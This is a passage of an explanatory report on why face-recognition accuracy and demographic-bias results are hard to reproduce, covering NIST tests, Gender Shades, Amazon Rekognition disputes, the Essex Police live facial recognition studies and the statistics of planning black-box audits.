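The pattern is similar, although the algorithms come from different developers. The gap between Poland and Vietnam is about 44-fold in the first column and 15-fold in the second. The smaller gap does not show that the field has improved by that much, because the age groups differ and each column describes only one algorithm. The 2026 chart also omits Somalia and Ethiopia, with no reason given, so its range could look narrower than it would with the 2019 countries. Singal also reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic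 disparities* (September 2026) that the differences persisted while the leading algorithms changed.

Searches against a database are harder to interpret, because a group's false positive rate also depends on how many similar people the database contains. In one of NIST's examples, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so the East Asian women had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match. Dividing 200 by 3.4 suggests that the software was about 60 times as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two Eastern European women. In another example, the rate for West African women was 19 times the Eastern European rate, but the database held only 10,675 West African women, so the same calculation raises the difference to about 50 times.

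These estimates are rough and assume that false matches occur within groups, that each group has a similar number of images per person, and that the software treats a search as a series of independent comparisons. NIST warns that its false positive table does not apply to other databases. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so an agency needs the results for the algorithm it uses.

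Releasing individual scores, with random codes in place of names, would let outsiders test some of these assumptions without seeing any face images. NIST has told developers that it does not intend to disclose "pre-decisional data" from its tests, which may include the scores.

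## Why are results on commercial systems hard to reproduce?

NIST has a copy of each program it tests, so it can rerun the same version. Researchers who test a commercial cloud service have no copy to rerun. They send images to the vendor's computers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over the internet, and get back a label or a score. Anyone with an account can do this cheaply. In 2022, Google charged $15 to classify the expressions in 10,000 face images, and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii, charged $5.

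A black-box test of a commercial biometric service is easy to run once but much harder to repeat, because the vendor can replace the model behind the API at any time. Customers often don't know how an update has affected results on their own data.

### How much do cloud services change?

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measured these changes by repeatedly sending the same inputs to the same services. The study tested three commercial services on each of six tasks, including speech recognition, image tagging and facial expression recognition. It ran three of the tasks in the spring of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the other three in autumn 2020 and early 2022. In total, it collected about 1.76 million answers, each with the service's confidence score.

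Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 service-dataset pairs, and some services got worse. The accuracy of Everypixel's image tagger on one large set of photographs fell by more than 20% in 16 months, and over 70% of its predictions changed.

A commercial system's answers can change a lot even when its accuracy changes little. On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the accuracy of IBM's speech service rose from 74.7% to 78.0% between 2020 and 2021, a net gain of 66 correct answers, but about 412 of its answers changed. Some of those may have been wrong both times, so the update may have fixed up to 239 answers and broken up to 173. A researcher who tested only a few speakers in 2020 and repeated the test a year later could have found the service better, worse or the same.

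Microsoft's speech service also gave confidence scores about 32% higher on the recordings where its answer stayed the same, while its overall accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.1%. A customer whose staff checked every answer below 90% confidence would have checked fewer answers, even though the service had not become more accurate. In a face recognition system, a similar shift would move pairs of faces across the match threshold even if nobody had changed the threshold.

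HAPI is weaker evidence about faces. Its only face task was recognising expressions, and Chen and colleagues called the shifts on that task almost negligible. In eight of the twelve pairings of service and dataset, accuracy was the same to a tenth of a percentage point in all three years, and the largest change was three points. They did not test face matching, so HAPI doesn't show how often vendors change it.

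### Gender Shades and its re-audit

Vendors changed their face services much more after researchers published embarrassing results. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in April and May 2017. A gender classifier labels a face as male or female and doesn't compare faces, so its errors are neither false matches nor false non-matches.

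The test images were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. In the re-audit reported in *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three services again on 21 August 2018, and also through those of Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American company.

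| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

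Amazon's and Kairos's classifiers made no mistakes on lighter men in 2018. Amazon's mislabelled 19% of all women as men, as VentureBeat reported.

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions by the time of the second. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. The re-audit could not reproduce the 2017 error rates because it used the same images on different software. This doesn't make the 2017 figures wrong, because they describe versions that the vendors later replaced.

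Outsiders also can't tell why the services improved. Statements from IBM and Microsoft implied that more diverse training data had helped, but neither company gave enough detail for anyone to check. The companies could also have tuned their classifiers to the portraits. The re-audit states that nobody shared the test set with the public or any company between the two audits, which, if true, makes tuning less likely. But Gender Shades has a footnote inviting readers to download the test set, and the portraits came from public websites.

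Gender Shades swaps the names of the positive predictive value and the true positive rate, a mistake readers can catch from the published numbers. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that belong to men. But the 34.7% it reports for IBM is the share of darker women that the service mislabelled, as most readers would have assumed. The test set had 271 darker women and 318 darker men. If IBM's service mislabelled 34.7% of the women (94) and 12.0% of the men (38), it labelled 177 women and 38 men as female. The positive predictive value is then 177 out of 215, or 82.3%, which is exactly the figure the paper prints as the true positive rate.

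Readers could not recalculate the results in "Gender Shades" at another threshold. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a gender label, while IBM also returned a confidence score. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised all three companies for choosing a threshold for customers and not letting them adjust it.

A system's measured error rate can depend heavily on how the test treats confidence scores. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, while the re-audit reported 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, whereas the auditors took the higher-scoring label for every face. Suppose a classifier mislabels 170 of 1,000 portraits, and 600 of its answers, including 21 wrong ones, have a confidence above 99%. Counting only those 600 gives an error rate of 3.5% instead of 17%, because the other 149 mistakes are excluded. Some of the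 gap between IBM's result and the re-audit's may have had other causes, but nobody could separate them without both sets of answers.

### What did Amazon get right?

Amazon disputed the re-audit as soon as it appeared. Matt Wood, a general manager at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, called the study misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post about the company's image analysis service. He objected to the study's task, the version of the service it tested and the missing threshold.

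Amazon's objection about the task had merit. Rekognition guesses attributes such as gender with one function and matches faces with another, and the two use different technology and training data. A 31% error rate in guessing gender is therefore very weak evidence of how often a police force using face matching would get the wrong person. But Amazon also sold the gender classification that the re-audit measured, so the result was relevant to anyone using that function. NIST later found that false match rates differ between groups, which made the broader concern plausible. It had not tested Rekognition, however, so its finding couldn't settle the matter for that system.

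The objection about the version was weaker. Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the re-audit, so the published figures described what customers were using in August, not in early 2019. An outsider could test the new version but could no longer check the old one.

Amazon was right that a study should report its threshold. But the 99% threshold in the post was a recommendation for police who use Rekognition to match faces, and it does not obviously apply to a classifier that chooses between two labels. A customer could ignore uncertain labels, as IBM did in its own test, but would then have no answer for some faces.

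Amazon also reported that it ran the November version on more than 12,000 images, chosen at random to represent 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy. The post gives no error rates and does not identify the images. Amazon also grouped people by ethnicity, while the re-audit grouped them by skin type, so even the full results would not have been directly comparable.

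AWS wrote that it had been unable to reproduce the re-audit. That is unsurprising if the researchers had not shared the portraits with any company. Amazon had the software, perhaps including the old version, but reproducing the result also required the researchers' portraits. Amazon said it had offered to collaborate and that the researchers had not taken up the offer.

### Members of Congress and the 80% threshold

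Amazon had already faced a similar argument about face matching. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, spent $12.33 on a test in which it built a database of 25,000 arrest photos in Amazon's Rekognition software and searched it with photographs of all 535 members of Congress. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the software wrongly matched 28 of them to someone who had been arrested.

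The ACLU had left the match threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, replied that the default was good for a broad range of general uses but that police should use 99%. Amazon's advice wasn't entirely consistent, since Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quoted a spokesperson who recommended "at least 95% or higher" for police. The transcript of a 2020 congressional hearing, House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), shows that one member thought somebody had lowered the threshold to 80% for the test, when 80% was the default for every customer.

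The ACLU had tested the product as Amazon delivered it, while Amazon defended its performance under the recommended settings. Both are legitimate to measure. Which one better predicts errors in police work depends on the thresholds police forces use, and neither side gave evidence of what those thresholds were.

Amazon's best evidence was a search at a 99% threshold, described in its 2019 post. The search compared photographs from parliamentary websites with Megaface, a set of a million images, and found no false matches. A rough calculation suggests that the threshold made a difference. The ACLU's 28 false matches came from about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000), which gives an FMR of about 1 in 480,000. If that rate applied to Megaface and the comparisons were independent, a search of a million images would return at least one false match about 88% of the time.

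The two tests used different pictures, though. Megaface's pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and snapshots taken at odd angles may resemble an official portrait less than a mugshot does. Amazon also did not report how many parliamentarians it had searched for, or how often Rekognition still recognised the right person at 99%.

Nearly 40% of the false matches in the ACLU's test involved people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Snow presented this as confirmation that face recognition is less accurate for darker-skinned people. It may be less accurate for them, but the result also depends on how many similar people were in the database, as with NIST's searches. The article doesn't give the make-up of the database or identify the 25,000 photographs the ACLU used.

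The ACLU and Amazon could have settled much of this dispute without sharing any images. If the ACLU had published the confidence scores of its 28 false matches, anyone could have counted how many were above 95% or 99%. Amazon could have published its scores for correct matches, which would have shown how many a 99% threshold rejected.

### Why was Rekognition missing from NIST's tests?

NIST could have provided a neutral result, but Amazon had not submitted Rekognition. AWS explained in a post that Rekognition could not be "downloaded" for testing elsewhere because it runs on many computers and uses several models along with Amazon's own storage and search systems. Testing its components in isolation, AWS said, would not replicate how customers use it. Amazon said it would welcome working with NIST to test the API. It edited the post on 1 February, a few days after publishing it, to correct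 its description of where testing with NIST stood.

NIST requires a library that runs on NIST's own computers without a network connection, so Amazon would have had to build something different from the service it sold. But Grother pointed out that other companies with cloud services had managed to do so. Microsoft, he said, had sent "very capable and very reliable software", and the test remained open to Amazon. The obstacle was therefore partly that Amazon was unwilling to build a version for NIST. Meredith Whittaker, then co-director of the AI Now Institute, went further at the 2020 hearing and told Congress that Amazon had refused to submit its algorithm.

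Even if NIST had tested a specially built library, customers would still have had to trust that it gave the same scores as the cloud service. At the same hearing, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, recommended that Congress direct NIST to test cloud systems as well. Such tests would be closer to what customers use, but NIST would have to send its sequestered images to the vendor's computers. Biometric Update reported in 2019 that IBM sold face recognition to local police and, like Amazon, had not taken part in NIST's tests.

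### Contracts and withdrawn products

In the United States, auditors who use a product in ways its vendor has not advertised may also breach the vendor's terms of service, or even the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The Gender Shades researchers and the re-auditors reduced this risk by opening accounts and sending images to the API, as ordinary developers do. This approach works only while the vendor offers such accounts, and auditors can't use it to learn how a police force has configured its own system.

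Vendors' terms of service and documentation may also contain no accuracy claims for auditors to check. In 2017, Face++'s terms disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and Buolamwini and Gebru found no results on existing gender classification tests in the documentation of the three companies they audited, so they had no vendor figures to test.

Some of the products are no longer available. After the protests over racial justice in June 2020, IBM shut down its face recognition API and left the business. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to the police until Congress regulated it. A ban on police customers does not stop researchers from testing a service, but without IBM's API, anyone who wanted to reproduce IBM's error rates in 2026 would need the company to have kept the old models and to agree to run them.

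| Published result | What prevents an outsider from reproducing it |
|---|---|
| Gender Shades on Microsoft and Face++ (2017) | Both companies released new versions in 2018 |
| Gender Shades and the re-audit on IBM (2017 and 2018) | IBM shut down the service in 2020 |
| The re-audit on Amazon (August 2018) | Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018 |
| The ACLU's search for members of Congress (July 2018) | Same update, and the ACLU's article does not identify the arrest photos |
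| Amazon's gender classification test (2018–19) | Amazon's post does not identify the images |

Researchers can still try to replicate the broader claims on current services. A new audit could show that a gender classifier makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women, or that it no longer does, but neither result would confirm or refute the 2017 figures.

Saving every answer preserves more of a result. Because Chen and colleagues published the answers they saved, other researchers can recalculate how accurate a service was in 2020, even if the vendor has since changed or withdrawn it. They can also find faults in the records. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) left out one speech dataset because it contained duplicate entries with conflicting predictions from the same service in the same period. The study also used Face++'s 2021 predictions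 for the largest set of faces because HAPI's download tool returned none for 2022, although the HAPI paper gives an accuracy of 64.1% for that year. Saved answers cover only the images sent at the time, so researchers cannot use them to learn how an old version would have handled a new face.

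## Why did two independent tests of one police system disagree?

Amazon and its critics argued about tests of different functions, versions and thresholds. Essex Police's live facial recognition system looks like an easier case, because two teams tested the same company's software in the same year and both reported how often it recognised people at threshold 55. One team found a rate of 50.7% and the other found 89.3%.

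Essex Police have used the system since August 2024. Its face recognition software comes from Corsight, an Israeli firm, and Digital Barriers supplies the rest. Cameras on a marked van film a street, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of about 2,000 images. If a comparison scores 55 or more, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. British police forces have a legal duty to consider whether their policies discriminate, and Essex Police commissioned both tests partly to meet that duty.

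### One test in the street and one on stored video

In February 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's cameras in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system recognised 50.7% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey wrote the Cambridge report, which the force published on its website in March 2026.

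The National Physical Laboratory got its 89.3% by running Corsight's Apollo 4 software on the Metropolitan Police's video from 2022. The police had collected that video for the laboratory's test of a rival product, NEC's NeoFace (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the laboratory used the same method both times. Police forces can therefore compare the two products on the same faces, but only on video from the same five summer days.

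Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the Essex deployments, called the Cambridge study a "broad replication" of the NEC test. His *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) summarises the study's design but omits several details that matter for the comparison.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time of filming | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
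| Volunteers | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Walks past the cameras | 2,251 observations, about 12 per actor | 3,988, about 10 per volunteer |
| Software | Corsight, version not in Jennings's summary | Corsight Apollo 4, run later on the recordings |
| Cameras | On marked police vans | Two, together covering the area |
| Light | A winter street | Bright, sunny days |
| Reference photographs | Not in Jennings's summary | Police-style portraits taken the same day |
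| Watchlist | Not in Jennings's summary | The volunteers plus about 180,000 custody photographs |
| A walk with no face detected | Not in Jennings's summary | Counts as a miss |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |

### What could explain a gap of 39 points?

Chance could not explain the disagreement. Cambridge's result would be least certain if the system recognised each actor either every time or never, because repeated walks would then add no information. In that case the standard error would be √(0.507 × 0.493 / 188), or about 3.6 percentage points, rising to about 5 points if only half the actors were on the watchlist. The laboratory's standard error was 0.9 points. Even using the 5-point figure for Cambridge, the gap between the results is more than seven times the combined standard error.

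The length of the watchlist probably isn't the reason either. A longer list gives the software more chances to rank a stranger above the right person, so the laboratory's huge list should have lowered its TPIR, if it had any effect. A small shift in Corsight's scoring scale between versions would not be enough to explain the disagreement, since the laboratory still measured a TPIR of 83.1% at threshold 63.

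Street conditions are a more plausible explanation. The laboratory's TPIR ranged from 84% to 93% across the five deployments, even though the volunteers had similar instructions and the weather was always good. A winter street could differ from those deployments more than they differed from one another, because low light blurs moving faces and people wear hoods and scarves. The Cambridge team studied how often something covered part of the actors' faces. But even the laboratory's lowest TPIR was more than 33 percentage points above the Cambridge result.

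The laboratory also made recognition fairly easy. It asked volunteers to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones, though they didn't have to look at the camera and some wore sunglasses or sunhats. The cameras may have missed more faces in Cambridge if the actors there behaved more like ordinary shoppers. If the software recognised the person on 89.3% of walks that gave it a usable face, and on none of the others, Cambridge's 50.7% would mean that 43% of walks produced no usable face. That share is high, but possible on a crowded pavement with badly placed cameras.

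Reference photographs could matter just as much. The laboratory took each volunteer's portrait on the day of the walks, in even light and without glasses. A real watchlist contains old custody pictures and, for missing people, photographs from relatives. If Cambridge used older or poorer pictures, its lower TPIR may be closer to what the police can expect. If it also used new portraits, something else must explain the difference.

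The software may also have been set up differently. At the time, the Essex system ignored faces less than 50 pixels across, so it would have missed people if the camera was too far away, however good the matching was. A live system also has to keep up with the crowd, whereas software processing a recording can take longer. The laboratory left the crowd in its video to make the workload realistic, but that doesn't show how well the installed system in Chelmsford kept up.

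The two tests differ in most of these respects, and no published test changes one while keeping the others fixed. If the Cambridge team kept its video, someone could run Apollo 4 on it with the original reference photographs. A result near 50% would suggest that the street, the cameras or the photographs caused the disagreement, while a result near 89% would suggest that the installed software did. Repeating the run with new portraits would then show how much the photographs mattered.

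In November 2025, an ethics committee that advises public services in Essex advised the force to take a simpler first step and bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). Six months later, Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) described both studies as showing a high level of performance but did not explain the gap in TPIR.

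### Seven false alerts from three people

The laboratory counted false alerts by running the video against the custody photographs alone, so any alert for a volunteer had to be wrong. It found seven false alerts in 3,988 walks, or 1 in 570, with about 180,000 photographs on the list.

Only three volunteers caused the seven false alerts: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. In the laboratory's results, the 60 Black women had an average false positive rate of 0.83%. Since only one of them had any false alerts, her own rate must have been 60 × 0.83%, or about 50%, which is five of her ten walks. The same calculation gives one alert for each of the two men.

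So the 3,988 walks are far from independent. A woman who looks like someone on the list will still look like that person when she walks past again a few minutes later. Treating every walk as independent would give a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, but the laboratory averaged over people and got 0.13. By that measure, its walks gave about as much information on false alerts as 1,000 independent walks would. Without this one woman, there would have been two false alerts in 3,978 walks, or about 1 in 2,000.

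The laboratory's figure of 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800 is an estimate. The laboratory scaled the rate by assuming that a list one hundredth as long produces one hundredth of the false alerts, so 1 in 570 becomes 1 in 57,000.

The laboratory had good reason to test a long list and scale the result down, because a short list would almost certainly have produced no false alerts. At a rate of 1 in 57,000, it would have expected only 0.07 false alerts in its 3,988 walks. But the scaling rule describes an average over many possible lists. Suppose each of the three volunteers resembled exactly one photograph among the 180,000. A random list of 1,800 would leave out all three about 97% of the time, and nobody in the test would set off a false alert. If the list included the woman's lookalike, her five alerts alone would give a rate of about 1 in 800.

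Essex Police misstated the estimate on their website, giving the likelihood of a false alert as less than 0.2%, or fewer than 1 in 57,000, but 0.2% is 1 in 500. The force may have combined the 0.17% rate observed for 180,000 photographs with the scaled rate for 1,800 photographs.

Results from real deployments are hard to reconcile with the estimate. Jennings counted four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces scanned over 76 deployments, or about 1 in 650,000. At 1 in 57,000, there should have been about 45 false alerts. The force's website gives the same four false alerts but only "more than 108,000" faces, which makes the rate about 1 in 27,000. Jennings's count seems more plausible, since a single deployment in October 2024 scanned 39,401 faces.

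If the low rate is right, it could have several explanations. The cameras may count one person several times. The Essex crowds may have included a larger share of White people than the laboratory's volunteers did, and no White volunteer had a false alert at threshold 55. Or poor live images may lower everyone's scores, which would reduce false alerts but make the system miss more people. This last explanation would fit the Cambridge result.

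In August 2025, the live Essex system wrongly matched a passer-by to a side-on photograph of a missing child with a score of 75.46. None of the false alerts in the laboratory test scored above 61. The laboratory's list contained only custody photographs, so its false positive rate may not apply to pictures like this one.

### Did the system recognise Black people more often?

Both tests found that the system recognised Black people more often. This is a disadvantage for someone the police want to arrest. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black, and that this warranted further investigation.

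In the Cambridge test, the system's recognition rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black participants than for White participants, a statistically significant difference. The laboratory's TPIR was 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for White ones, and it reported no significant difference between ethnic groups. Each figure has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the gap of 3.2 points has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7. The laboratory's data are therefore consistent with either no difference or a difference of several points.

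The two gaps may reflect the same underlying difference. In an easy test, most people score well above the threshold, so slightly lower scores cause few missed recognitions. In a harder test, more people score close to the threshold, so the same difference in scores causes more. Comparing odds, meaning recognised walks divided by missed walks, is one way to allow for this. The laboratory's odds were 9.9 for Black volunteers and 7.1 for White volunteers, a ratio of 1.4. If about half of all walks were recognised, the same ratio would give rates of about 54% and 46%, a gap of 8 points, which is close to what Cambridge found.

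The largest difference in the laboratory's results was between Black men (94.3%) and White men (86.5%). The laboratory tested all six ethnicity and gender combinations together and got a p-value of 0.15, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups were really the same. It did not publish the other p-values in the table below, which are new calculations from its averages, standard errors and group sizes.

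| Question | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Do the six groups differ, if individual results vary equally within each? | Analysis of variance | 0.15 (published) |
| Do the six groups differ, if some vary more than others? | Welch's analysis of variance | about 0.02 |
| Do Black men and White men differ? | Welch's t-test | about 0.002 |
| Do they differ, allowing for all 15 possible pairs? | The same, multiplied by 15 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

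The third p-value is misleading by itself. Six groups form 15 pairs, and anyone who tests the most extreme pair after seeing the results will often find a "significant" difference by luck. Multiplying the p-value by 15 is a cautious correction for this, and the corrected value is still below 0.05, the usual limit for significance.

The second test does not single out a pair of groups. Unlike the published test, it does not assume that results vary by the same amount in every group. That assumption looks doubtful because results for individual White men varied about twice as much as those for Black men. The laboratory also dropped the assumption whenever it compared only two groups.

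These calculations don't prove that the software treats Black and White men differently. More Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the highest TPIR, than on any other day, so some of the difference may come from the conditions in Piccadilly Circus. Many volunteers probably had a perfect or near-perfect score, which would make the p-values less reliable. To settle the question, the laboratory would need to release one line of data per volunteer, with their group, the day, the number of walks and the number of recognitions.

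False alerts also raise a question of fairness. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the Cambridge report as finding six false identifications, including four of Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If the errors were independent and equally likely for everyone observed, the chance of four or more involving Black people would be about 3%. That calculation doesn't hold if one actor caused several of the errors, as one woman did in the laboratory's test. The Cambridge team called the finding suggestive but not conclusive.

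The laboratory's results differed significantly between groups at thresholds 40 and 50. At 40, with the full list, the FPIR was 10.2% for Black women and 0.24% for White women. At 55, the laboratory had too few false alerts to tell whether the groups differed. Essex Police nevertheless wrote that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

### Why did the force keep the threshold at 55?

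The Cambridge team suggested lowering the threshold, which would catch more wanted people. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need. He said the force could go down to 51, but that 1.7% more identifications were not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55.

Taylor's trade-off looks different for a watchlist of the size Essex uses, because the 0.23% matches the laboratory's results for 180,000 photographs. By the scaling rule, a threshold of 51 would add about one false alert per 39,000 faces with a list of 2,000. An average Essex deployment scans 34,000 faces, so it would have slightly less than one extra false alert. Without scaling, it would have 78. The benefit may also be larger than 1.7%, because the Cambridge result suggests that the live system misses many more people than the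 laboratory's test did, and some of them may score just below 55.

The force had already tried a lower threshold after a false alert in Southend in October 2024, when it reran the footage at threshold 40 and got four more alerts. The pictures seemed to show people on the watchlist, and although officers could not be sure, the force concluded that the system had missed four wanted people. But with 1,322 people on the list and 39,401 faces in the crowd, the laboratory's overall rate for threshold 40 would give about eight false alerts, and its rate for White volunteers about one. Some or all of the four could therefore have been people who were not on the watchlist.

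### The pause and the return

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025 and have given more than one reason. Jennings wrote that the force paused its use after three false alerts in nine days, but also listed the pause among the force's responses to the Cambridge report. Essex Police mentioned only the Cambridge report. A spokesperson cited potential bias when Computer Weekly asked what had prompted the decision (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*).

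Both reasons could be true. The force received the laboratory's report three months after the Cambridge one and discussed both with the ethics committee on 20 November, so the Cambridge results must have arrived by about late August. The false alerts also occurred around then. The pause became public only in March 2026, through an audit by the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

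In its operating procedure, Essex Police (2026) attributed the three false alerts from August to the quality of the watchlist pictures and not to an error in the algorithm. That explanation fits the first alert, whose picture was only 1.9 kilobytes, better than the other two. Jennings described the second picture as of reasonable quality. The third, of the missing child, was more than twice the recommended file size, although its side-on angle may have made it unsuitable.

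During the pause, the minimum width at which the software compares a face on camera rose from 50 pixels to 60. The software also now rejects watchlist pictures in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. Corsight altered the algorithm too, and told the force that it had reduced the difference in recognition between groups. The Cambridge result certainly describes the older algorithm, and the 89.3% probably does too, because Jennings dates the laboratory's test to May 2025, before the Cambridge report reached the force. The force's documents cite no independent test of the new algorithm.

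Deployments resumed in April 2026. In Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the company reported 22 deployments, 353,000 faces, 173 alerts and no false matches. The laboratory's estimate of 1 in 57,000 would predict about six false alerts, so the live rate again seems to be lower. The system now alerts on about one face in 2,000, compared with one in 7,400 before the pause. It may be recognising more wanted people, but the new minimum size may also have reduced the number of faces it counts.

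None of these figures gives a TPIR, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras. According to ecda, Essex Police told the ethics committee that they cannot determine whom the algorithm has missed. Someone would have to send volunteers past the cameras again to find out whether the new version recognises closer to half or nine-tenths of the people it should.

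## What can an auditor learn without the test data or the code?

Only Essex Police can add volunteers to the force's watchlist, so outsiders cannot repeat either test of its system. But if a vendor sells face matching as a cloud service, an auditor can run a black-box test with their own pictures. The number of people the auditor recruits mostly determines what the audit can establish.

### Planning the queries

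Suppose a vendor advertises that its service rejects at most 1% of same-person pairs at the recommended threshold. Before sending any photographs, the auditor should decide which results would support or refute this claim. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. With one pair of photographs from each of 300 people, no rejections would support the vendor's claim at 95% confidence, seven or more would refute it, and one to six would be inconclusive. Cen and Alur compare the starting presumption to the burden of proof in law. After four rejections, the product stays on sale if the regulator presumes that it meets the claim, but the vendor needs a larger test if it has to prove the claim.

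The auditor then recruits people who resemble the service's users. They have to agree to be photographed and to let the auditor send the pictures to the vendor and keep them for later tests. Because the photographs are new, they can't have been in the vendor's training data. Two photographs of the same person taken minutes apart would make the test too easy, and ISO/IEC requires testers to report the time between them. Testers must also report the system, the date, the thresholds and how they found their volunteers, but ISO/IEC makes an estimate of the uncertainty optional.

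For each query, the auditor saves the date, the settings, the software version if the service reports one, and the complete answer. The auditor records "no face found" as a separate result, because rules differ on how to count it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies fingerprint and face logins under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021). These rules count a login as a false rejection if every attempt to capture the finger or face fails, but leave failed captures out of the false accept rate.

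If the service returns similarity scores, one set of queries is enough to calculate both error rates at every threshold. This can show how much a result depends on the threshold. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Metropolitan Police's NEC software, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 raised the number of Black people wrongly flagged from 4 to 22, according to a workshop report by Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald, in *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing*. If the service returns only "match" or "no match", the auditor has to resend every pair at each threshold, which is possible only if the vendor lets customers change the threshold. Either way, the auditor should name in advance the threshold that will decide the claim, to avoid choosing the one that gives the most striking result.

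To detect later changes, the auditor resends a fixed subset of the pairs, perhaps every month. Sending the subset twice on the first day shows whether the scores vary even when the vendor changes nothing. If the two sets of scores match, any later difference means the vendor has changed something. With 200 pairs, the probability of detecting an update that alters a random 2% of the answers is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Scores are more sensitive than yes-or-no answers, since an update can shift every score without moving many of them across the threshold.

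### How many people does a claim need?

If a system makes errors at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. By this "rule of three", an auditor who sees no errors in n such trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support an FMR of one in a million, the auditor therefore needs about 3 million independent comparisons between strangers without a false match.

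Measuring a false match rate as low as one in a million takes even more comparisons, about 30 million. Under ISO/IEC's "rule of 30", a test needs at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one.

The auditor can compare each person with everyone else. A group of n people forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 2,450 people yield just over 3 million. But these pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 2,449 of them. If each person could appear only once, 2,450 people would yield 1,225 pairs. The table shows the highest FMR consistent with finding no false matches, calculated with the rule of three.

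| People | Pairs of strangers | Limit if all pairs were independent | Limit using each person once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 in 1,650 | 1 in 17 |
| 245 | 29,890 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 41 |
| 775 | 299,925 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 129 |
| 2,450 | 3,000,025 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 408 |

The FIDO Alliance uses the more generous limits, asking for 245 people to support a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and 775 to support 1 in 100,000. ISO/IEC also sees little merit in using each person only once, because the extra pairs gained by reusing people reduce the uncertainty. The reduction is smaller than the number of extra pairs suggests, by an amount that depends on how unevenly the false matches are distributed.

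Biometric researchers call people who match unusually many strangers "wolves". Suppose one person in 5,000 is a wolf whom the service confuses with one stranger in 200, and the service makes no other false matches. The true FMR is then 2 in a million. An audit of 2,450 people would include no wolf about 61% of the time. It would then find no false matches, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the FMR was below 1 in a million. With 3 million independent pairs, the chance of that mistake would be about 0.25%. The example is extreme, but in the laboratory's test of the Essex software, one woman probably caused five of the seven false alerts.

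### Resampling people instead of comparisons

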